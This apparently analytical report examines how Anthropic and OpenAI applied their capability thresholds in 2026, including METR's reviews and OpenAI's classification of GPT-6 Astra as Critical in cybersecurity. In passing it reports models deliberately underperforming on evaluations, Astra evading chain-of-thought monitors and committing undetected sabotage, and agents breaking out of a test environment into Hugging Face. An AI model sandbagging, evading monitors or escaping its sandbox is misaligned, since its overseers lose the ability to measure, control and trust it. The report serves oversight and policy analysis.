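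"Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold" can therefore mean two things. The first is that nobody has shown that the model can do the work of a leading weapons specialist. A company can say this after thorough testing, but also after a few easy tests or none. If that is enough to keep a model in the lower class, weak testing benefits the company, and a model can also stay there by deliberately underperforming. The safety firm Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology and chemistry questions, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release.

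The stronger meaning is that Anthropic has shown that the model can't do this work. The 2025 policy required something close to that before a model could keep the lower protections. Under such a rule, a company whose tests are too weak to show inability must apply the higher protections, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests. But inability gets harder to prove as models improve. If the available tests become too easy for every new model, all of them will be placed in the higher class, which will no longer distinguish dangerous models from merely capable ones.

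The classification makes less practical difference for Mythos 5.2 than it did for Opus 4, because crossing the higher threshold would mainly extend the existing ASL-3 protections to a wider range of biological and chemical questions. Some of those questions come from people developing vaccines, who would bear much of the burden if Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the threshold and turned out to be wrong.

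## What happened when Anthropic neared its threshold for automated AI research?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives the company's reasons for worrying about automated research. Very fast research in fields such as weapons could upset the balance of power between countries or within them. If the models doing the research had dangerous goals of their own, people could lose control of them. Faster AI research would also make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic's best guess was that automated research is the most likely of the dangers it considers to transform the world, though its staff disagreed about how likely that was.

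In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its best model was below the threshold. By the summer its models were so close that whether they had crossed it depended on small differences in measurement and wording. Anthropic also changed the wording, replacing the threshold in February and revising the new one in April and July.

### A survey of sixteen people

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 at the start of February, the two thresholds in force came from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). A model reached the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic could rule out both by showing that a model could not do something easier, namely a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

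That shortcut was little help with Opus 4.6, which could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not always reliably. Most of Anthropic's other evidence was no longer reassuring either.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from a software engineering benchmark | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| Internal tests: improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
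| Internal tests: scaled-down research projects | Scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out the level of an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | No one thought the model met the threshold, by Anthropic's count |
| Speed of improvement from model to model | Fairly steady over the past year, with low confidence |

*The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes Anthropic's system card as saying that most of the company's automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out this level of ability. That left the survey as the main evidence. Anthropic asked staff whether, with better tools and three months of work, the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Staff said it could not manage a loosely defined task for a week on its own and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They also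 estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold but admitted that this was "getting harder to demonstrate" with concrete tests. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model was safe to release under its existing protections, but he wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had gone ahead "based on a survey of Anthropic employees. Yikes." He added that every other company's system was worse.

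A finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower threshold would have changed little in practice. That threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the model would not do serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published such a case anyway, the *Sabotage Risk Report*, on 10 February. It had promised when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, to do this for more capable models.

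### What METR found in the survey

Anthropic gave the survey questions and other unpublished material to METR, which finished its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* on 27 April. Five of the 16 employees surveyed had at first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

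One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it means the person's answer was missing rather than negative. METR said an accurate summary would be that 15 people had judged the model unlikely to meet the threshold and one had not answered. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

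Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and not with the other 11, so the number who thought the model might qualify could fall but not rise. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. Only the 1% estimate supports calling the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also criticised the small sample and the framing of the key question, which appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Its own trials with software developers had also left it doubtful that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

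METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Anthropic did not have the evidence from those months of public use when it made its decision. The company seems to have been right, but part of the evidence for that is that it released the model and nothing went wrong, and a threshold should identify danger before release. The review was also partly out of date when METR finished it, because it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic released in April.

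### How the wording changed

| Version | What counts as crossing | Compared with what? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Lower threshold: automating an entry-level researcher's work. Higher threshold: a year of progress, observed or projected, equal to two average years | Average progress from early 2018 to early 2024, roughly 35-fold a year |
| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | A model could compress two years of progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
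| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that "could" lead to more acceleration | The speed Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | The same, except that further acceleration must seem "likely" | The same, and also the fastest extended progress seen without significant help from AI |

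Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the lower threshold in the same month that the company's tests stopped being able to rule it out. Some of what was attached to it continued under a separate threshold for sabotage by AI models, which committed Anthropic to report on its models' goals and abilities and on how it monitored them. But the policy no longer had an early threshold for automation itself. Anthropic has written in every version since then that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but as of version 3.4 it had not added one.

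The change in April was harder to classify as stricter or looser. Until then, Anthropic had compared progress with a fixed period in the past. It had arrived at 35-fold a year by multiplying three estimates: 4.2-fold growth in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from more efficient algorithms, and a 3-fold gain from improvements made after a model's main training. Anyone could check or dispute those figures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead compared progress with what the company would have expected if AI had not been helping much. This is closer to what people want to know, since buying far more chips could also double progress. But nobody can observe a world in which AI wasn't helping, so the baseline became Anthropic's own estimate.

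Version 3.1 also listed replacing research staff and accelerating progress as separate routes to the threshold. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued mainly that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. One of METR's criticisms was that AI could speed up progress enormously without automating everything, for example if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research.

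The July revision made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose AI progress once peaked at 10 units a year, would now run at 6 without help from AI, and runs at 12 with it. That would cross the April threshold, because 12 is twice 6. To cross the July threshold, progress would also have to reach 20, twice the earlier peak.

Anthropic explained the revision in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If AI is only offsetting a slowdown that has other causes, progress may well continue at a steady pace. The company wants the threshold to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which models build better models, which then build even better ones. The revision makes sense for that purpose.

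It makes less sense for another of Anthropic's worries. The company warns in the same policy that models at this stage may be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments and may be able to tamper with the evidence. In the invented example, half of all progress would come from AI. How far Anthropic can trust its evidence depends on how much of the work the models do, whether or not total progress has doubled.

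The timing also looks bad. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and METR later judged the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. The timing alone doesn't show bad faith, since the old wording may have been poor. Classifying the July models under both wordings would be a fair test of whether the revision mattered. If they also fell short of the April threshold, the revision didn't change the result.

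### What counts as doubling

The threshold can be met in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as "within a factor of 5". This is much more demanding than replacing one entry-level researcher.

The second is that the overall speed of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic doesn't have to prove the cause, so this part of the test is fairly easy to meet. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

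Anthropic explains in a footnote that doubling the speed of progress means getting two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, computing power grows 3-fold in an ordinary year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together are equivalent to 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Two years of this progress in one year would be a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, not the 18-fold gain that comes from doubling 9.

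If progress runs at *f* times the ordinary speed, the gain in a year is 9 to the power of *f*.

| Speed compared with the baseline | Gain in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold |
| 1.3 | about 17-fold |
| 1.9 | about 65-fold |
| 1.97 | about 76-fold |
| 2 | 81-fold |
| 3 | 729-fold |

The 9 is an illustration, not an estimate of how fast AI is improving. Anthropic also warns against confusing faster progress with more productive researchers. If every researcher got twice as much done, they would still be sharing the same computers and waiting for the same experiments to finish, so progress might speed up by much less. The staff estimate in February that Opus 4.6 had doubled their output therefore did not mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

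### Just under two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic said that this had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company was less confident in its assessment than before, because its best tests could no longer detect improvements.

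Anthropic also had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than Mythos. The company did not plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development in general, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model in-house protects the public from people who would misuse it, but does much less to reduce the risks of automated research, because that research would happen in the company's own laboratory.

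METR saw a private version of the report and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. From one of the indicators in the private version, METR calculated that progress was running at 1.97 times the baseline. At that rate, a year brings about 11 days less than two years' worth of ordinary progress. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been accurate at 1.2, so readers couldn't tell from it how close the figure was to 2.

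METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers leaned towards thinking they had not. These views are compatible because METR regards the threshold as an early warning, which a model can set off while still being fairly safe.

Measurement cannot settle whether 1.97 should count as crossing the threshold. That would require distinguishing 1.97 from 2.03 using only one of several indicators and an estimate of how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. A different but equally reasonable estimate could have put the same models on the other side of the threshold.

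### METR's separate estimate for October

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. The assessment was not a review of the August report. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI itself was responsible for much of the increase.

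The October estimate was very uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). The range does not apply to the 1.97 figure, which METR calculated from other evidence about earlier models, but it gives an idea of how precisely anyone can currently measure the speed of AI progress. It is 1.7 wide, more than fifty times the gap between 1.97 and 2. In Anthropic's example, it covers gains from 17-fold to 729-fold in a year.

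METR's estimate of "about twice as fast" in October does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR's comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to progress without significant help from AI. Researchers were already using AI tools in that period, so a comparison with a world without them might give a higher figure. But the July wording also requires progress twice as fast as the fastest extended progress on record, which might be faster than the average for METR's period. The other parts of the test appear easier to meet, because METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration and found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

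Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, because instructions for speeding up AI research would be dangerous in the hands of a careless competitor, and publishing them could hasten what the threshold is supposed to warn about. But such instructions are also valuable trade secrets, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Safety and commercial motives would lead to the same redactions, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain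 about it.

Chan and Huamani got no immediate comment from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay on 12 September, while METR was still at work, urging AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. Mowshowitz took the estimate as a sign that time was running out, and wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He accepted that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could run into a bottleneck. The extrapolation fails if the true figure is near 1.3, but if it is near 3, Anthropic passed its threshold some time ago.

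### Crossing a threshold before any model does

Anthropic can also determine that it has reached the threshold even if none of its current models could replace its researchers and progress has not yet doubled, because the second route requires only that the company "observe or expect" a doubling. Suppose it measures progress at 1.8 times the baseline in November and forecasts 2.2 times for the following year because it is about to start using a better model for research. It could then conclude that it has reached the threshold, provided the other conditions hold.

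Forecasts have been part of the threshold since version 2.1, which counted projected as well as observed progress. There is a good reason to include them, since a company that waits for a full year of measurements will find out too late if progress is about to take off. But a forecast leaves more to judgement than a measurement does, and the people making this one work for the company. It isn't obvious which answer they would prefer, because an announcement that AI is about to double the speed of research might lead investors to expect enormous profits but also give regulators a reason to step in.

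The wording also makes it unclear which models cross the threshold. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the automated-research threshold, and several of its promises apply only to highly capable models. But the second route describes the speed of progress, which is not a property of any one model. Suppose the company expects a doubling next year. Version 3.4 doesn't specify whether today's best model would count as highly capable or only the model that brings about the doubling, so the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to decide.

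### What a crossing requires

Once Anthropic determines that it has crossed the threshold, its plan has five parts:

- It carries out "moonshot" research projects, looking for unconventional ways to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers in the world.
- It collects records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats, for suspicious behaviour by employees or models, and for training that departs from its published principles for Claude.
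- It examines Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings, and tests whether its own audits would detect a problem.
- It gets better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, a goal it said in October that it had met.
- It publishes Risk Reports on all this, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

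The review is less of an extra burden than it sounds. Anthropic's detailed provisions require it only if the report also omits information that matters for judging the risk, and METR had already reviewed both 2026 reports without such a requirement.

Under the plan, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second, all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments of that kind, and Anthropic must at least match their precautions. If several companies are racing and some of them are careless, neither promise applies, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

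The 2025 policy required any model that reached the higher threshold to have, at minimum, security that would stop even a state from stealing its weights. Version 3.4 lists security roughly at that level among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. The company's plan for itself commits it to researching such security, but not to having it in place by the time a model crosses the threshold.

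The burden of proof has also shifted. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could rule that out, and METR's finding that a crossing was plausible would have made it hard to rule out for the July models. Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold only if Anthropic determines that it does, so a model that has plausibly crossed the threshold can still be treated as below it.

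## What changed when OpenAI put a model in its highest risk class?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest class in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI began selling Astra 27 days after it first announced that the model might be Critical. In 2025, Fortune had summed up the company's earlier policy as a promise not to release anything above "medium risk".

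### What Critical meant in 2023 and in 2025

Both versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework define Critical ability in cybersecurity largely in terms of zero-day exploits, which are ways to break in using software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), gave each model two ratings, one with its protections off and one with them on. OpenAI dropped the second rating in version 2.

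| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First way to reach Critical | Finding zero-days and writing working exploits "across all software projects", without human help | The same, but in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Second way | Planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal | Unchanged |
| Condition for further development | Protections bring the remaining risk down to High or lower | OpenAI halts development until it has specified a Critical standard for safeguards and security, and then needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
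| Condition for release | Protections bring the remaining risk down to Medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| How OpenAI judges the protections | It repeats the ability tests on the protected model | It assesses how well each safeguard works |

Neither version banned Critical models outright. Fortune's "medium risk" referred to the 2023 rating of a model with its protections in place, so OpenAI could have released a model with Critical abilities if its protections worked well enough. Restricting the model to trusted customers counted as a protection. Even while development was on hold, OpenAI could continue work that made the model safer.

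The 2023 conditions were more definite, however. A Critical model had to score one level lower before OpenAI could develop it further, and two levels lower before release, on the same tests that had put it in the class. OpenAI later called this way of testing flawed, reasonably, because testing the model alone shows little about whether the company would catch and ban an abusive customer. But the later standard, "sufficiently minimize," sets no required score, and the chief executive or a delegate decides what is sufficient.

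OpenAI had also worked through an example in 2023 that resembled what later happened. In the example, staff discover a better way of prompting a model and forecast that its successor will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the successor until it has put protections in place, and an outside audit confirms that they work before any training that would take the model to Critical. Under version 2, OpenAI decides case by case whether to have outsiders test its safeguards.

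OpenAI can end the halt in version 2 by writing a standard, although the halt sounds stricter than anything in the 2023 text. Version 2 contains several pages of security practices for High models and none for Critical ones, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It did not publish an update in time and classified Astra under the April 2025 version. It therefore had to work out what the Critical class required when it already had a model that might be Critical.

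The definition itself moved in the opposite direction and became easier to meet, since it now requires "many" systems rather than "all software projects". Mowshowitz had complained in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the 2023 version's Critical thresholds seemed too high, given that a mistake could be fatal. Astra would almost certainly not have met the 2023 definition in the first of the two ways it allowed, though it might have met it in the second.

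### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI was already holding back some of its training when Astra's test results came in. Earlier that summer, AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved. Afterwards, OpenAI put a two-week pause on some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

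On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". Constantin thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

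Read strictly, "halt further development" required OpenAI to stop all capability work on Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet determined that the model was Critical, and that it was setting higher standards as it went. The text allows both answers, so the clause commits the company to less than the word "halt" suggests.

The controls still used a lot of computing power and held up work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first.

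It is hard to tell how much of the delay resulted from the classification, because the Hugging Face break-in had already prompted some of the same precautions. The pauses had roughly the following causes.

| Cause | What OpenAI paused |
|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Use of advanced models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet, and some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
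| Astra may be Critical (7 August) | Work on Astra that did not meet the new controls |
| A research model gains limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, 20 September to 1 October |

*Managing frontier AI risk* describes the last of these pauses. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, citing both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. The two broadest pauses followed incidents in which a model had reached something it was not supposed to, while the risk class led to a narrower pause.

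### Was Astra really Critical?

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all made public between June and August. Astra scored 39% on the new test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

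The more important evidence came from tests led by experts. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that let it run commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system, which let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system. Withholding the details of unpatched flaws is sensible, but it means outsiders must take much of this evidence on trust.

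The published examples don't quite meet the definition. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not say how many would be enough. The definition also requires a model to work "without human intervention", while OpenAI describes Astra in its announcement as working "without a person guiding each step", which would allow some help.

Irregular, a security firm that tested the model with OpenAI's cooperation, found more limited abilities. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system, but it solved none of the hardest group of challenges and could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". It also wrote a working exploit for a common browser, but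 the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain a break-in, was switched off for the test. With ordinary browser settings, an attacker would need another flaw to get past the sandbox.

OpenAI put Astra in the higher class, though it could have used these results to argue that Astra was a very strong High model. The best outside evidence for that decision came three months later. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that Astra and its successor had broken into its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

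The institute had not planted a way into this network, so the models had to find their own. Doing so is close to the second way a model can reach Critical, which is a new attack on a well-protected target. The institute thought the result supported OpenAI's rating. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error had given them more access at the start than intended.

The simulated company also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. That may matter a good deal, because Astra barely improved on its predecessor at evading detection, scoring 52% on Irregular's challenges compared with 51%. A company whose security staff are watching the network might do much better against Astra than the simulated one did. Even so, the rating looks right, or at least well within what the definition allows. A finding that Astra was no more than High would have been much harder to defend.

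### Did the class do its job?

One argument that the classification made a difference is that OpenAI restricted what customers could do with Astra. At launch, the model would help with defensive work such as checking code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities at first, and security professionals in a programme called Daybreak Blue were to get access later.

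OpenAI had also strengthened the protections. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a jailbreak test, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol attacked the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when its safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added to the system card that finding no failures in such tests doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

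Critics can point out that the highest risk class delayed a product by only weeks. OpenAI wrote the requirements while the product was waiting, then decided that it had met them. It was due to make Astra, without the restricted functions, available to ChatGPT users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans within days of the launch. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists the launch of a product called GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

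One of the safeguards had also become less dependable with Astra, the most dangerous model OpenAI had released. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI had seen such evasion mainly when testers asked for it, and Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall.

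Classifying Astra as Critical led OpenAI to tighten security, increase monitoring and narrow access, and the company would probably have done less for a model it considered High. It had never promised to keep a Critical model off the market. But nobody outside OpenAI could have said in July what standard Astra would have to meet before release. Because none had been set in advance, critics could object to the decision but could not show that Astra had failed.

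The Astra case also partly tests the idea that companies resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. The evidence was mixed, and OpenAI chose the class that was worse for its business, which counts against the idea. It then gave up some weeks of training and some sales of the riskiest functions. A long delay, or a decision that the safeguards were not good enough for release, would be stronger evidence against the idea.

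### Danger as a selling point

When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it cited the model's 100% score on ExploitBench as evidence of its abilities. Two days later it cited the same score in the launch announcement, where it described Astra as state-of-the-art in cybersecurity, among other things. A model that can break into a browser can also find the holes in a customer's software before criminals do, and many companies would pay for that. Because a Critical rating comes from a safety process, those companies can treat it as authoritative evidence that the model is exceptionally good at this work.

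Investors might draw the same conclusion. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Commercial pressure can therefore lead a developer to raise a model's risk rating as well as lower it.

Whether a company has an incentive to claim a Critical rating depends on what the class requires. If it required a company to stop developing the model for a year, hardly any company would claim the rating for publicity. If it means a delay of a few weeks, some extra computing costs and a few restricted functions, the publicity could outweigh the burden. Weakening the requirements therefore also makes the rating less informative, because a company gives up less by claiming it.

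Rating a model as riskier than it is would needlessly burden legitimate security work, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. If companies gave every new release their highest risk rating, people would also stop paying attention to the warnings.

OpenAI does not seem to have given Astra its rating mainly for publicity. It paused a lot of work when it could have kept quiet, and the AI Security Institute's tests support the rating. A company that only wanted to advertise could publish its test scores without putting the model in a class that brings obligations.

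A developer profits most from a model that has extraordinary abilities and safeguards good enough for it to be sold. The company therefore has little reason to understate the model's abilities and a strong reason to judge its safeguards generously. The judgement about safeguards needs more outside checking, but most of the independent evidence on Astra concerns its abilities. For instance, the AI Security Institute tested Astra with its safeguards turned off, so the result cannot show whether they were sufficient.

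### Rules that depend less on the class

On 18 August OpenAI told reporters it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The same day, The Next Web covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said research leaders for each risk reported to its head of safety.

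By early December, OpenAI had not published a new version of the framework, and High and Critical were still in use. Most of what it has published since August is organised by stages of a model's life. For example, it now requires separate reviews before staff use a model and before release. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

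If these practices become the rule, whether a model is rated High or Critical will matter less. Companies would have less reason to argue about borderline cases, and they could no longer avoid basic precautions by finding that a model fell just short of a threshold. The change would also remove the only point at which OpenAI had promised in writing to halt, unless the new framework contains another.

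Since August, OpenAI has required its new monitoring whenever a model "of Sol capability or higher" is trained or tested with tools. This is still a capability threshold, but it compares a model with one of OpenAI's own products rather than with a description of what an attacker could do. It is easy to apply while OpenAI's models resemble one another. A smaller model that was worse than Sol at most things but better at hacking would be harder to classify.

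OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all developers would share, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, though OpenAI has not proposed a pass mark. Astra would be a difficult case for this check because OpenAI found it harder to monitor than the model it replaced.

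## Do ratings loosen when the rated party pays for the rating or does it itself?

AI companies have classified too few models for anyone to calculate how often they settle doubtful cases in their own favour. Finance offers far more evidence. Agencies and banks have rated more than a million bonds and loans, and economists can look up which borrowers later defaulted.

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays an agency to rate them. Large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and those estimates help determine how much capital regulators make them hold. The banks are the closer match to AI developers, but the agencies show how payment and competition can affect ratings even when somebody else does the rating.

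### When the borrower pays

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use a scale from AAA, the safest, down to D, for borrowers that have defaulted, and Moody's uses a similar one. A bond rated BBB− or higher is "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative grade", or junk. Regulators forbid some insurers and other investors to hold junk, so a company rated just below investment grade has fewer possible lenders and pays more interest.

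Investors originally paid for credit ratings. In the early 1970s, the agencies instead began charging the issuer, the company that sells the bond. The change came as cheap photocopying made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing ratings with people who hadn't paid, according to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011). By 2008, S&P's minimum fee for a corporate issuer was $67,500.

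Moody's started charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

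S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this rise saved an issuer roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If a change in S&P's methods had caused the rise, the other bonds' ratings would probably have risen too.

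S&P became more generous to the companies it rated when they became its customers, but this doesn't prove that the new ratings were less accurate. S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying, and Moody's was not a neutral benchmark, because issuers were paying it.

Charging investors again might not solve the problem. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds offering higher interest. Investors whose rules permit only highly rated bonds can also benefit from a generous rating, because it lets them buy bonds with better returns. When rules depend on a rating, anyone who benefits from a high one may press for leniency, whether or not they issued the bond.

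### When a third agency arrives

American politicians and regulators had long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested whether it did, using the growth of Fitch. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check whether S&P and Moody's behaved differently where Fitch had a larger share.

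Both agencies became more generous where Fitch's market share was higher. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), ratings rose by the equivalent of upgrading about one firm in five by one step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time, the estimate fell to about one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker.

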